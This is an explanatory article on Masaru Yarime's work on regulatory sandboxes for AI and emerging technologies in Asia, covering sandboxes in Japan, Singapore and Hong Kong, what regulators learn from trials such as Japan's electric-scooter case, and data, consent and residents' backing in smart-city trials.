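# Masaru Yarime on regulatory sandboxes for AI and emerging technologies in Asia

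## What a regulatory sandbox is, and Yarime's work on the subject

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product or service for a limited time and on a limited scale, under supervision and with some rules adjusted. Financial regulators ran the first sandboxes in the 2010s, for new payment and investment services. Governments have since opened sandboxes for drones, telemedicine, energy trading and self-driving cars. Masaru Yarime, a scholar of innovation policy in Hong Kong, published a chapter in 2020 that discussed their use in smart cities, which use sensors, networks and data analysis to run services such as transport, energy and health care.

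### Yarime and the 2020 report

Yarime is an associate professor of public policy and of environment and sustainability at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). According to his HKUST faculty profile, *Masaru YARIME*, he also co-directs the university's AI Ethics and Governance Lab and holds visiting or honorary posts at University College London, the University of Tokyo and Tohoku University, although the Tokyo post ended in March 2026 according to *鎗目 雅*, his entry in the Japanese researcher directory researchmap. He trained as a chemical engineer in Tokyo and at the California Institute of Technology, then earned a doctorate in the economics and policy of innovation and technological change at Maastricht in 2003. Before joining HKUST in 2018, he worked at a Japanese government science policy institute and, for about a decade, at the University of Tokyo. His early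 publications deal with environmental regulation and technological change in the chlor-alkali industry, which makes chlorine and caustic soda. Since 2017 he has published regularly on smart cities and data.

Very little of this work is directly about sandboxes. Only one title in the publication list in HKUST's *Prof. Masaru YARIME* contains the word, that of the 23-page 2020 chapter, which Yarime wrote alone. The other texts below address the subject indirectly, through smart-city policy, data governance (the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, see, share and use data, and for what purpose) or the question of how tightly to regulate AI.

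| Year | Text | Co-authors | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Facilitating data-intensive approaches to innovation for sustainability* | none | journal article |
| 2018 | *Examining Technological Innovation Systems of Smart Cities* | Martin Karlsson | book chapter |
| 2020 | *Facilitating innovation for smart cities* | none | book chapter |
| 2020 | *Governing Data-driven Innovation for Sustainability* | none | chapter in a policy report |
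| 2023 | *Policy Designs for Adaptive Governance of Disruptive Technologies* | Zhizhao Li, Yuqing Guo, Xun Wu | journal article |
| 2024 | *Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* | Siqi Xie, Ning Luo | journal article |
| 2024 | *Balancing the Tradeoff between Regulation and Innovation for Artificial Intelligence* | Keith Jin Deng Chan, Gleb Papyshev | journal article |

The sandbox chapter belongs to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a report backed by the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU), the United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), and Google. The project began at a summit in Bangkok in December 2018, according to Keio University's *New Open-Access Publication* (2020). Google.org, the company's charitable arm, funded it, according to ESCAP's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*. Jiro Kokuryo, vice-president of Keio,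 was the academic lead, and the university, which is in Tokyo, hosted the first working meeting in June 2019. The advisory board and project members then reviewed the draft papers at two online meetings, in October 2019 and February 2020. APRU and Keio published the eight papers in September 2020.

This is a policy paper, written for officials. APRU's *AI for Social Good network releases new report* (2020) gives the purpose as informing policymakers in the region. Yarime's researchmap entry marks the paper as peer reviewed, but the review that Keio University describes was done by the project's own board and members, not by anonymous journal referees. APRU's recommendations from the whole report included taking manageable risks and to "conduct controlled testing before large scale tech implementation". That is close to the idea of a sandbox, but it is the project's recommendation and can't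 be attributed to Yarime alone.

### The parts of a sandbox

In *The role of sandboxes in promoting flexibility and innovation*, a policy note for the OECD, Attrey, Lesher and Lomax (2020) compared sandboxes across countries and industries and found that many share the same parts. The first is an entry test, in which the firm usually has to show that its idea is new, would benefit consumers or society, is ready for trial, and needs the sandbox. To show need, the firm often has to name the rule that stands in its way.

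British energy regulation shows that this last requirement can rule out many firms. The electricity market code generally bars a household from having more than one supplier, which blocks schemes in which neighbours sell power to one another. Ofgem, the energy regulator, opened a sandbox in February 2017 for firms facing such problems. Most of the firms that approached it in 2018 needed only advice on how to work within the existing rules. By the time Attrey and colleagues wrote, Ofgem had found a real barrier and offered a sandbox in only three cases.

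A trial typically lasts between 6 and 24 months, and the regulator may also confine it to an industry or a place. When the US aviation authority invited proposals for drone flights that its rules forbade, it chose ten of 149 applicants and gave them 30 months to fly in areas fixed in advance.

During the trial the regulator relaxes particular rules for the firm, but watches it more closely than usual and tends to add other safeguards. Attrey and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund review of eight sandboxes, including Singapore's and Hong Kong's, for fintech (financial services built on new digital technology). All eight had safeguards, such as caps on the number of customers or the value of the service, extra reporting, added consumer protection, or a statement of which rules the regulator would not waive.

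The last part of a sandbox is the exit. When the trial ends, the firm must meet the ordinary rules or stop, unless the government changes the rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a paper on the European Union's plans, lists clear entry and exit criteria and data collection throughout as requirements, and argues that a sandbox should produce evidence for reform as well as a tested product. This evidence is usually called regulatory learning, meaning what a regulator finds out from a trial and uses to keep, change or write a rule.

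Regulatory sandboxes began in Britain. EY's *Regulatory Sandbox* dates the idea to 2015, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms there, opened the first working scheme in 2016. The scheme gave firms temporary relief from some compliance requirements while they tested products under supervision. By the early 2020s, more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes. The EU has since extended the approach from finance to AI, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the AI sandbox a central feature of that law.

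### Pilots, testbeds, zones and rulings

Several other policy tools look like sandboxes, and the labels are not much help in telling them apart. The American drone scheme was officially a "pilot program", and people often call sandboxes for self-driving cars "testbeds". A more useful test is whether anyone has adjusted a rule, and for whom.

A pilot project tries out a product or policy on a small scale and can do so entirely within existing law. A technical testbed is a site or facility for finding out whether a machine works. Engineers can test a self-driving shuttle's brakes on a closed track, for example, but the transport ministry learns little from this about its licensing rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* reports the OECD's view that a sandbox is worthwhile where the rules are uncertain and a live test can show what a consultation or pilot could not easily show.

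A special economic zone changes the rules for everyone inside a boundary, usually for an open-ended period, whereas a sandbox changes them for an approved project until that project ends. Some arrangements combine features of both. Before Japan had its present scheme, its government considered setting aside three places where it could temporarily suspend rules on drones and driverless vehicles, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Japan may set up regulatory sandboxes to test drones, self-driving vehicles*. Japan's later Super City law also applies by area.

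The last related procedure is a ruling on whether a law applies at all. Japan's Grey Zone Elimination System has offered such rulings since January 2014. A company submits a business plan and learns in advance whether a regulation covers it. Digital Agency's *Special Program for New Businesses, Grey Zone Elimination Program* also describes a second procedure, introduced at the same time, under which a ministry can grant an exception to one company at a time if the company ensures safety. The exception procedure had some success. It let firms use modified bicycles for deliveries, and the government made the change permanent once it had proved harmless. But both procedures work only for applicants that already know what their business will look like, so a firm with only a prototype could not use either. IFLR's *Japan*, a legal trade article, gives this requirement as the reason the procedures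 did less for new businesses than the government had hoped.

### Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong

Japan filled that gap in June 2018 with a sandbox under the Act on Special Measures for Productivity Improvement. Parliament made it permanent in 2021 by revising the Act on Strengthening Industrial Competitiveness. The sandbox covers every industry, and foreign companies and individuals may apply as well as Japanese firms. The Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet, offers no subsidy. In most cases it considers tests of three to six months approvable, though some have run for a year.

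The procedure has five steps:

1. The applicant consults a team in the Cabinet Secretariat, the single point of contact, and works out a plan with it.
2. The applicant submits the plan to the minister or ministers responsible for the rules in question. The plan must name the relevant laws, explain how participants will give consent, and put forward a hypothesis about how the rule could change while still protecting what it exists to protect.
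3. The minister decides whether to certify the plan, after consulting an expert committee in the Cabinet Office that reviews the minister's reasons. This makes it harder for a ministry to turn down a plan quietly.
4. The applicant runs the test.
5. The ministries take legislative or other action to remove or relax rules on the basis of the results.

Surprisingly for a sandbox, a plan must comply with existing law to be approved. The Cabinet Secretariat advertises tests "outside existing regulations", but this mostly means that a plan can be drafted so that a rule does not apply to the test. Riding an electric scooter on a public road without a licence was illegal, so a scooter-sharing company ran its test on a university campus, which does not count as a public road. A trading platform for crypto assets took no fees and kept its participants few so that it would not count as a business. Other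 applicants obeyed the rules. A drug company that wanted to sell medicines from vending machines in railway stations put the machines in a licensed shop, with a qualified person approving each sale. Estate agents who wanted to send contract documents electronically also sent the signed paper copies.

An applicant can ask for an actual relaxation of the rules, which the law calls a special regulatory measure, but this takes longer to prepare. Of the 33 plans the Cabinet Secretariat lists as approved up to March 2025, only one includes such a measure, a 2020 test of insurance in which individuals pool small sums to cover each other. Under the strict definition of a sandbox, which requires some rules to be adjusted, most of the Japanese tests are closer to supervised pilots. They differ from ordinary pilots in the fifth step, which links the result back to the rule.

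Of the 152 participating entities on the same list, 113 are property firms that took part in a single test, so participation in the scheme was less broad than it may sound from the total. AI appears in none of the 33 titles, although the Cabinet Secretariat puts it first among the technologies it has in mind. Blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, appears in eight.

Singapore's best-known sandbox is for finance and is run by one regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank. MAS launched it in November 2016 and set out the process from application to exit in published guidelines. According to HKUST's *Hong Kong Towards a Leading Global FinTech Hub*, MAS runs two versions: one that it can tailor to a complex business model, and a fast track, Sandbox Express, for low-risk products that the market already understands. Fintech firms may enter, and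 a product can pass the novelty test by being new to Singapore even if it exists elsewhere. MAS relaxes some legal and regulatory requirements to suit the firm. These must be financial rules, since a financial regulator cannot waive traffic or pharmacy law, so a smart-city service that runs across several fields would need several regulators. Singapore's health ministry opened its own sandbox in 2018 for telemedicine and other new forms of care, with set standards for clinical safety, data protection and incident reporting.

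Hong Kong's design was the narrowest of the three. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority set up its Fintech Supervisory Sandbox in 2016 for "authorized institutions", the banks and other deposit-takers it already supervised. WatersTechnology's *Hong Kong Government Sets Up Fintech Sandbox* quotes the authority as saying that the sandbox would let these institutions run live tests sooner, before a formal launch, and collect real data from them. The authority described it as a more flexible "supervisory arrangement", so the flexibility was in how it supervised banks and what it expected of them before a launch. A start-up without a banking licence could take part only if a bank brought it in, whereas Japan's scheme was open to applications from individuals.

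Yarime's publications cover Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong very unevenly. Six titles in HKUST's list concern smart cities in Japan, one of them in comparison with Sweden. Singapore appears in one title, an article with Ian Varela Soares and Magdalena Klemun that compares how six countries regulate data centres. No title names Hong Kong, where Yarime works. *Innovation Systems of Smart Cities*, Yarime's report for a Japanese grant from 2018 to 2020, describes a research project that compared Japan, the United States, Europe and China. None of the listed titles is a study of fintech sandboxes. The HKUST report on fintech hubs comes from the university's business school and is not on Yarime's list.

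## The argument that sandboxes help regulators learn

A year before the chapter appeared, Yarime made the case for sandboxes in a newspaper article. Yarime (2019), in *Smart city test bed*, proposed an international regulatory sandbox for the Greater Bay Area, a region of about 70 million people made up of Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong. The argument concerns data-driven innovation, meaning new products and services that depend on collecting, sharing and analysing large amounts of data, including AI. It has four steps:

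1. These technologies draw their insights from data that people generate by using them, so developers have to learn from real use and adapt.
2. Cities should therefore let people try the technologies at an early stage.
3. Trial and error of this kind raises concerns about safety, security and privacy, so someone has to govern it.
4. A sandbox lets companies test products in a live market while keeping safeguards in place.

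In this version of the argument, the company learns. Yarime lists three potential benefits: innovators would get to market faster and more cheaply, find finance more easily because the rules would be less uncertain, and be able to test more products. None of these is knowledge a regulator would gain. The conclusion that sandboxes help regulators learn requires two further premises: that regulators lack knowledge a trial could supply, and that the results reach them in a form they can use to keep, change or write a rule.

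Yarime's 2017 article in the journal *Sustainability Science* has an earlier form of the idea. It is about using open data to make cities more sustainable, and how patchy data, incompatible standards, and unsettled questions of ownership and privacy get in the way. These obstacles differ between fields such as energy, water, health and transport, so Yarime suggested sorting the fields by their data arrangements and choosing policies to suit. According to Science Trends' *Data-intensive Approaches To Creating Innovation For Sustainable Smart Cities*, a summary of the article, cities that want to make better decisions with data should "create safe spaces for experimentation", refine their methods over repeated rounds and involve "evaluation communities". The summary doesn't mention sandboxes or relaxing rules, so calling this an early sandbox proposal would be a stretch. But it does include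 a role for people who evaluate the results, which the newspaper article does not.

Yarime discussed sandboxes again on 3 November 2020, at an online summit held to promote the APRU report. UN ESCAP's *AI for Social Good* (2020), an account of the summit, has one sentence on the talk, which covered effective and ineffective sandboxes and the need to work with the various groups involved in a city when regulating safety and the environment. The remark just before that sentence, that AI makes unintended outcomes hard to predict, is the premise about regulators' ignorance, but it is the account's own and can't be credited to Yarime.

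### What regulators don't know

Japanese officials have stated this premise themselves. Yo Okada, who led the Cabinet Secretariat's sandbox unit, told an audience in Singapore in November 2023 that government authorities "frequently lack comprehensive knowledge" of new technology, according to *Unlocking opportunities*, the Secretariat's transcript of the session.

*Regulatory Sandbox* (Yamamoto and Kusu, 2025), by two lawyers in Tokyo, describes the problem as a deadlock. Ministries don't want to change a rule without data on what would happen, and companies can't collect the data because the rule forbids the activity. A small, temporary trial can break the deadlock. This is a stronger argument than the claim that technology moves fast, because it explains why ordinary methods fail. A consultation on electric scooters, for example, would collect opinions but no figures on how people ride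 them without a licence, as long as riding without one is illegal.

The argument applies only to questions of fact, though. A trial can show how often riders hit pedestrians, but not how many collisions a city should accept in return for easier travel. Many disputes about new technology are at least partly about value judgments like this, and more data may narrow them without settling them.

### Japan's record

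Japan is a good test of the premise about results because its scheme obliges ministries to consider reform after each trial. Okada said in Singapore that the Cabinet Secretariat had a mechanism to speed up ministries that moved too slowly.

The number of trials is small. The government had approved more than 20 by the time it made the scheme permanent in 2021, 29 by March 2023, 30 by that November and 33 by March 2025. That is no more than a dozen new projects in almost four years, a slower rate than in the first three. Japan's economy ministry, which handles a large share of the cases, reported in May 2026 that it had approved 21 sandbox projects in total and none in the year to March 2026. In the same year it answered 15 requests under the Grey Zone Elimination System, the older procedure for finding out whether a rule applies, bringing that total to 302. The older procedure's head start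 of more than four years can't explain the difference in that year. Most of these companies apparently wanted to know what the law was, as Ofgem found with British energy firms. Such a ruling answers the company's legal question but produces no evidence about how a technology behaves.

It is less clear how many of the trials changed a rule. Okada (2023) gives two examples in *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox*, a slide presentation from March of that year. The Road Traffic Act was changed after the trials of electric scooters. Other trials led to special provisions on how a business gives notice when it transfers a claim, such as a debt owed to it, to someone else. According to Okada, these provisions now allow financial firms to run demonstrations with blockchain, so one result of the first experiments was to make further experiments possible. Because the two changes are only examples, two out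 of 29 is a minimum and can't be used as a success rate.

#### Electric scooters

The scheme's supporters cite the scooter case most often, and it shows the process from start to finish. Japanese law classed electric scooters as motorised bicycles, so riders needed a driving licence, a helmet and a number plate, and had to stay off pavements and out of bicycle lanes. Luup, a start-up that wanted to rent out scooters, thought few customers would accept these rules. After the usual consultation, it applied to the sandbox on 2 October 2019 and received approval on 17 October.

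Luup ran the trial on a university campus, off the public roads. Riders had to be at least 18 and belong to the university. They read safety instructions at a parking point, rode free of charge within a marked area and returned the scooter to a parking point. The company also supplied three- and four-wheeled models, which it hoped would suit older people. It aimed to collect data on the vehicles' safety, how they mixed with pedestrians and bicycles, demand, and whether the business could work. It also aimed to propose suitable rules. A second company, mobby ride, ran a similar trial.

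According to Okada, the government then used data from the trials to ease the rules in stages. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and the new rules took effect on 1 July 2023, more than three and a half years after Luup's approval. They created a new class of vehicle with a top speed of 20 km/h, down from 30 km/h. Anyone aged 16 or over may ride one without a licence, helmets are recommended but optional, and riders may use bicycle lanes.

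This is how regulatory learning should work. The government wrote a new rule that allowed easier access in exchange for a lower speed, rather than keeping or dropping the old one. But the campus trial could not have tested all of the new rule. Nobody aged 16 or 17 took part, nor did tourists or others without ties to the university. Okada's slides describe campus roads as similar to public ones, but a campus presumably has fewer lorries and taxis. The later stages may have filled some of these gaps.

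It's also uncertain how much the trials contributed. Companies were lobbying for scooter rental in many countries at the time, and Japan might have changed its law anyway. The account of the trials' influence may well be right, but it comes from the official in charge of the scheme, interviewed on stage by a man who had worked on it for six years.

#### Bottles without labels

A trial by Coca-Cola's Japanese company was designed more like an experiment. Food and recycling rules require drinks to carry certain product information, which for most plastic bottles means a label. The company wanted to print the information on the vending machine instead, and estimated that this could prevent about 4,600 tons of plastic waste a year. It applied in June 2023 and received approval in July.

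The company put machines in offices that only a limited group of people could enter, and gave the water away. For the first three months, the machines held only ordinary labelled bottles, and staff checked the recycling bins to see how many people had removed the labels. For the next three months, the machines held both labelled and unlabelled bottles. The company expected people to prefer the unlabelled bottles, and to remove labels from ordinary bottles more often after seeing them. Survey respondents were asked whether the information on the machine seemed as good as the information on a label.

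Only the survey bears directly on the purpose of the rule, which is to keep buyers informed. The other two measurements concern tastes and habits. Even the survey has limits, because a person taking free water in an office has little reason to study the product information, unlike a shopper with an allergy who is choosing between drinks. Yamamoto and Kusu report that the government reviewed the rules after the trial ended in January 2024, but, writing in August 2025, they mention no amendment. A review that leaves a rule in place can still count as learning if the regulator had good reasons and gives them. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator decided to keep the rule or just didn't act.

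### Singapore, Hong Kong and their neighbours

Almost 90 percent of sandboxes in Southeast Asia focus on developing products, and only a few include a policy or regulation among their desired outcomes, according to research described in Manila Bulletin's *A deep dive into regulatory sandboxes* (2024). The figure covers the region as a whole and doesn't show how Singapore compares with its neighbours. It does suggest that most governments in the region had the benefits on Yarime's 2019 list in mind.

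One exception is Indonesia's 2023 health sandbox, which brought regulators and service providers together to look at new business models and their risks. The Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* credits it with solid recommendations for evidence-based health regulation and says it "reportedly" helped hospitals protect patients and their data. But recommendations are not yet rule changes, and second-hand reports are weak evidence that protection improved.

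A column on VoxEU, a website for economic policy research, notes that few systematic evaluations of sandboxes exist and that claims about their benefits come from regulators and participants. Like Yarime, it lists market entry and finance among the benefits, and it adds better sharing of knowledge between innovators and regulators. Market entry and finance are easier to measure than learning, since a researcher can count product launches or compare the money that firms raised. To measure what a regulator learned, a researcher would need to know what officials believed before and after the trial, and whether they could have learned the same from a cheaper source.

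The newer AI schemes in the two cities are mostly for learning how to use and test AI. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened a sandbox for generative AI with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Banks try out uses of the technology with technical help and feedback from their supervisor. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which a government agency set up, ran a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testers. The foundation published lessons on testing methods. Neither city has a general AI law that these schemes could waive.

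### What is there to relax?

This is a problem for the idea of an AI sandbox in much of Asia. The EU can relax rules within its AI Act, which sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has little that a regulator could suspend, because it tasks the government with promoting and steering AI, asks businesses to cooperate and sets no fines. *AI White Paper 2.0*, a Japanese policy document from 2026, says that the act has put the country's institutional foundation for AI in place, but the act places few restrictions on developers.

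ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, describes a framework for deciding when a sandbox is appropriate. The decision depends on what the experiment is for, whether a law permits it and which existing rules stand in the way. Japan may have no rules that stand in the way of a chatbot.

Many other AI products face obstacles in older laws. Walking robots run on AI, for example, but they must meet certain standards to use public roads. After Sendai and Kitakyushu raised the matter, a July 2026 draft from Japan's Cabinet Office on the country's special zones set a deadline of the end of 2026 for clarifying those standards. Medical diagnosis, lending and driving also have rules written without AI in mind, and a sandbox can relax them. Even so, Okada's slides label only one project in Japan's national scheme as AI, and it involved coffee vending machines.

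A sandbox can also be useful before any rule exists. In the 2000s the central bank of the Philippines let companies that weren't banks test mobile money, for which it had no established rules. It supervised the tests closely and issued guidelines on electronic money five years later. The companies got permission and some certainty, and the regulator saw how the service worked before writing guidelines. An AI sandbox in Japan could likewise give officials evidence to help them decide whether a binding rule is needed. But a company facing no legal obstacle has less reason to apply, so the regulator would have to offer something else, such as advice or public data, or require companies to take part.

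### From a small trial to general use

The most serious objection to learning from sandboxes is that a few selected trials show little about use at scale, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose that a trial records 1,000 scooter rides and no serious injuries. If the chance of serious injury per ride is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* rides is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, or 3 in 1,000 here, so the trial can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only injury rates above that. In a country where people take 10 million rides a year, a rate just below 3 in 1,000 would mean almost 30,000 serious injuries a year. Small trials can help regulators find common problems, such as confusing instructions or scooters left in doorways, but are likely to miss rare, serious ones.

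More rides would help with this, but other effects appear only at scale. Twenty scooters on a campus don't block pavements or draw passengers away from buses. Volunteers at a university may also be more careful than the public, and a company that knows officials are watching has a strong reason to maintain its vehicles well. Regulators' entry tests add to the bias because they favour applicants who are ready and well organised.

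Defenders of sandboxes can fairly reply that without a trial, regulators often have no data at all. A trial can improve on guesswork without settling the question. A regulator can also expand what it allows in steps, as Okada says Japan did with scooters, and treat each step as a test for the next. Japan's regional sandbox, a separate scheme for self-driving vehicles and drones in special zones, takes a related approach, which Yamamoto and Kusu describe as reducing the checks before a trial and strengthening monitoring and evaluation afterwards. Expanding in steps only works if the government is willing to reverse a step, which becomes hard once a company has thousands of scooters on the street and customers who like them.

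A regulator that expands limits in steps has to decide when to move them. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo studied a version of this problem in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). In their model, a company privately learns about a technology's benefits and harms while developing it. The regulator can influence the company with taxes or subsidies, but doesn't know what the company will learn or how. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn. That policy resembles a sandbox. It puts no extra tax on development up to a fixed limit, so the company is free to respond to what it discovers, including by giving up, but it stops development at the limit however optimistic the company is. Without a hard limit, a company that grows only slightly more optimistic at each stage might continue long after society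 would want it to stop, and the resulting harm in the model has no upper bound.

In the model, if the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with the regulator's own information, so a company's growing confidence is not enough to justify raising it. In Japan the applicant designs the test, runs it and reports the data to the ministry, so most of what the ministry knows about the trial comes from the company that wants the rule changed. To set the limit as the model recommends, the ministry would need its own means of checking, such as inspectors, access to the raw data or an independent evaluator.

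## Data, consent and residents in smart-city trials

Luup's scooter trial produced data about people at a university who had chosen to ride. Smart-city trials often collect data about anyone nearby, including people who have never heard of the trial. This makes smart-city trials harder to contain than the financial trials for which regulators designed the first sandboxes.

### Who is in the trial

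In a fintech trial, the people affected are mostly customers who have signed up. The company can warn them about the risks, and they can usually close their accounts if they change their minds. The regulator can also cap their number, though *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a trial needs enough customers to produce statistically relevant data.

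City trials tend to have a geographic boundary. *The Role of Smart Cities in Ethical Design Framework* (2025) recommends limiting trials to one area or function, as Rotterdam did with its "Smart Port", because this lowers the financial and operational risk. The boundary determines where a company may put its equipment, but people and data cross it all day. In a policy brief, the Datasphere Initiative (2024) notes that personal information can be intertwined with data about a whole community, and that several organisations can use the same data at once.

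In an invented example, a town lets a company run a three-month trial to shorten waits for buses. The company fits 40 bus stops with sensors that pick up signals from passing phones and replace each phone's identifier with a code. It also recruits 500 volunteers to install an app and share their journeys, and they can delete the app if they change their minds. The 20,000 other people who pass the sensors each day have not agreed to take part, and can opt out only by switching off their phones or avoiding the bus stops.

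The codes also give residents only limited protection. If the same code appears at one suburban stop at 7:10 every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and at the hospital stop half an hour later, a neighbour with access to the records could probably work out who is having dialysis. The company can delete the records when the trial ends, but by then the town may have moved a bus route because of them, which also affects people who never went near a sensor.

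### Linking data without a central store

Yarime has connected sandboxes with data sharing since at least 2019. Yarime's grant report lists five conference talks between 2019 and 2021 with "regulatory sandbox" in the title, one of them about open data. *Institutional Development of Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* (Xie, Luo and Yarime, 2023) contains a specific design for handling city data. However, it came out three years after the sandbox chapter and is not about sandboxes, so its design can't be attributed to the chapter.

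The design is a data-linkage platform that a software vendor builds and the local government runs. Public agencies or companies offer services through it if residents agree. Each organisation keeps its own records, so the platform doesn't need a large central database. Providers must open their application programming interfaces (APIs), which are the rules one program follows to request data from another.

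In the invented town, the bus company would keep its ticket records and the hospital would keep its appointment records. The trial would ask the bus company how many passengers boarded at a certain stop between 8 and 9 a.m., without copying the whole database. A thief who broke into one system wouldn't get the contents of the others. The open interfaces address dependence on one supplier. If only the sensor company knew how its system exchanged data, the town would find it hard to replace that company after the trial.

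But separate storage doesn't stop anyone from combining the answers. Xie and colleagues warn that AI can identify a person by combining different parts of their data. Shenzhen, the city they studied, tries to limit this risk by withholding data about groups of fewer than 20 people from users of its platforms. Subtraction can defeat a rule like that. If 24 people boarded at a stop and 23 were under 65, both totals are large enough to release, but together they show that one passenger was 65 or older.

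Open interfaces have a limit of their own. They make a request technically possible, but someone still has to decide whether to grant it.

### Trustees and consent

Other writers propose giving that decision to independent trustees, an option Xie and colleagues do not discuss. *Towards a Smart City Data Trust* (2019), from MaRS, an innovation centre in Toronto, defines a data trust as a legal and technical arrangement for sharing data in which the trustees have a fiduciary responsibility. This means they must put the interests of the people they act for ahead of their own. A trust could help the 20,000 passers-by, who can't be expected to read every request for data about them, and it would take the decision away from the company that wants the data.

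In a six-month study, the University of Hong Kong set up a small data trust with contributions from the metro operator, three bus companies and Octopus, the city's payment card operator. *Oct 2020 Updates on HK Inter-Modal Transport Data-Sharing Programme* (2020), by the consultancy Access Partnership, reports that operators agreed to share data with the trust in strict confidence. They expected the analysis to make their operations more efficient, and wanted more flexible regulation for new services.

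Access Partnership's *Intermodal Transport Data Sharing Programme Final Report* states that about 7 percent of the passenger journeys covered used more than one kind of transport. The trust held too little data to explain some of the return journeys, and the report recommends adding data on taxis, minibuses, ferries, trams, walking and cycling. The study is decent evidence that companies will hand data to a third party they trust, but it also shows how a trust can come under pressure to collect more. Each new source would make the analysis more useful but also reveal more about where individual people go.

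A trust can also fail for legal reasons, however good its trustees are, because they can't permit what the law forbids. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a waterfront district full of sensors, with an Urban Data Trust to oversee the data. In a law article, Botero Arcila (2025) argues that this trust was incompatible with Canadian data protection law, and questions whether Waterfront Toronto, the public body responsible for the site, had the authority to let Sidewalk collect the information.

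Xie and colleagues say residents' consent is particularly crucial on a linkage platform. Consent means little unless people know what is being collected, why, and for how long, and can refuse without losing the service. The invented town could meet these conditions for the app's volunteers. A notice at the bus stop would tell everyone else about the sensors but give them no real choice.

A privacy impact assessment can fill part of this gap. Before a trial, the city works out what could go wrong with the data and changes the plan if necessary. According to HKUST, Yarime contributed in 2023 to a model policy for such assessments that covers every stage from collecting data to disposing of it. Modern Diplomacy's *Cities Present Models for Using Data for Social Impact* (2023) reports that the Japanese city of Tsukuba adapted an assessment policy to its own circumstances with help from an international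 smart-city alliance, but doesn't say whether Yarime had worked on that policy. In the invented town, an assessor might ask why the sensors need to recognise a phone on a second day when counting passengers would be enough. However, a city eager to host a trial may not look hard for reasons to change it.

### Japan's Super City law

If residents can't opt out individually, a city can ask them to decide collectively, as Japan's Super City law requires. The law amended the rules on National Strategic Special Zones, areas where the government can make exceptions to national regulations. A 2019 version of the bill went back for revision, and the final version took effect in September 2020.

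Wray (2020) reports in *Japan passes ‘super cities’ bill to reduce delays in technology roll-outs* that municipalities must prove they have residents' backing before they submit a plan to the central government. The Cabinet Office then arranges exceptions with the ministries concerned, and can pursue several at once, which suits services that span several fields. The plans rely on a data-linkage platform, or "city operating system", which collects data from government, companies and residents for uses including cashless payments, telemedicine and facial recognition. By June 2020, 51 local authorities had submitted ideas, and Japanese media expected the government to choose about five.

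On paper, this requirement is broader than the one in Japan's national sandbox because it covers residents who never sign up as well as test participants.

How much a requirement for residents' backing protects them depends on what counts as backing. A referendum, a city council vote and a survey of a few hundred people could all qualify, but they would give residents different degrees of power to stop a plan. The official summary, the Cabinet Office's *Super City Initiative*, includes a promise of "citizen participation" but does not set a test for it or explain how the designated cities showed residents' support. It is more specific about regulators' support. Municipalities in a related health care scheme need at least one proposed reform that the responsible agency has broadly accepted, and others that are ready for discussion.

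A smart-city guide from the Cabinet Office describes how the city of Kakogawa sought agreement to install 1,475 cameras, mainly along routes to schools, though the guide doesn't present this as a Super City case. The cameras also contain Bluetooth equipment that helps keep track of elderly people. Before installing them, the city passed an ordinance and agreed rules with the local police. The mayor explained the plan at open meetings in 12 places, and the city ran a questionnaire.

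This process gave residents a chance to object before the cameras went up and written rules they could cite afterwards. But no one could opt out individually, so a parent whose objection failed couldn't exempt a child from being filmed on the way to school. Meetings for residents also leave out commuters and visitors, whom the cameras film too.

Residents also may not know what they are agreeing to. They might support a bus service and later find that the same platform runs facial recognition. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Japan's cities for a Super-Aged Society*, the platform is also meant to follow a common standard, so that other municipalities can adopt a service developed in one Super City with few changes. That is convenient for the companies and could save public money, but agreement in Tsukuba, a Super City, is weak evidence of what people want elsewhere. Asking residents in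 each city to decide on each major new use would be slower but would fit the idea of residents' backing much better.

Criticism of smart cities in Japan is partly about this distance between planners and residents. In *Paved with Good Intentions*, a law-journal comment on Japan and South Korea, Arend (2025) warns that planners with grand plans for a city can easily lose sight of the people in it. The warning is about smart cities in general and is not evidence that the Super City law has harmed anyone's privacy.

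### Shenzhen

The paper by Xie and colleagues is mainly a case study of data governance in Shenzhen, the Chinese technology centre across the border from Hong Kong, and does not study a sandbox. The researchers twice interviewed one employee of the cloud business of Tencent, a large internet company that builds systems for the city, but interviewed no residents. They also read government documents, including internal ones from Nanshan, the first district to introduce the city's main data project.

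That project, Zhi Wang ("net weaving"), began in 2013. Departments had been keeping separate records, and online services had left out the city's many migrant workers because they lacked local household registration. Shenzhen divided itself into 15,000 small areas and collected information with mobile devices, partly through community workers who went door to door. This went into a single database that departments across the government could use. Under rules from 2015, the city owns all the data its departments collect, and a department needs special approval to withhold data from the others.

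Centralisation made public services easier to use and let the city plan for people it had previously known little about. Residents got much less control. Xie and colleagues class their role as "tokenism", because they could comment and complain but couldn't help run the system or see its data. They suggest letting residents oversee how the data is used, and perhaps using the project's own voting system to decide what it may be used for.

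Even with strong central government support, Shenzhen had trouble getting people to share data. Departments lacked well-established rules for exchanging it. Companies found it hard to put a value on their data, which discouraged them from trading it. Companies and residents also had little incentive to volunteer information, and some of what they gave might be inaccurate. Inaccurate data would also be a problem in a sandbox, because regulators may write flawed rules based on it.

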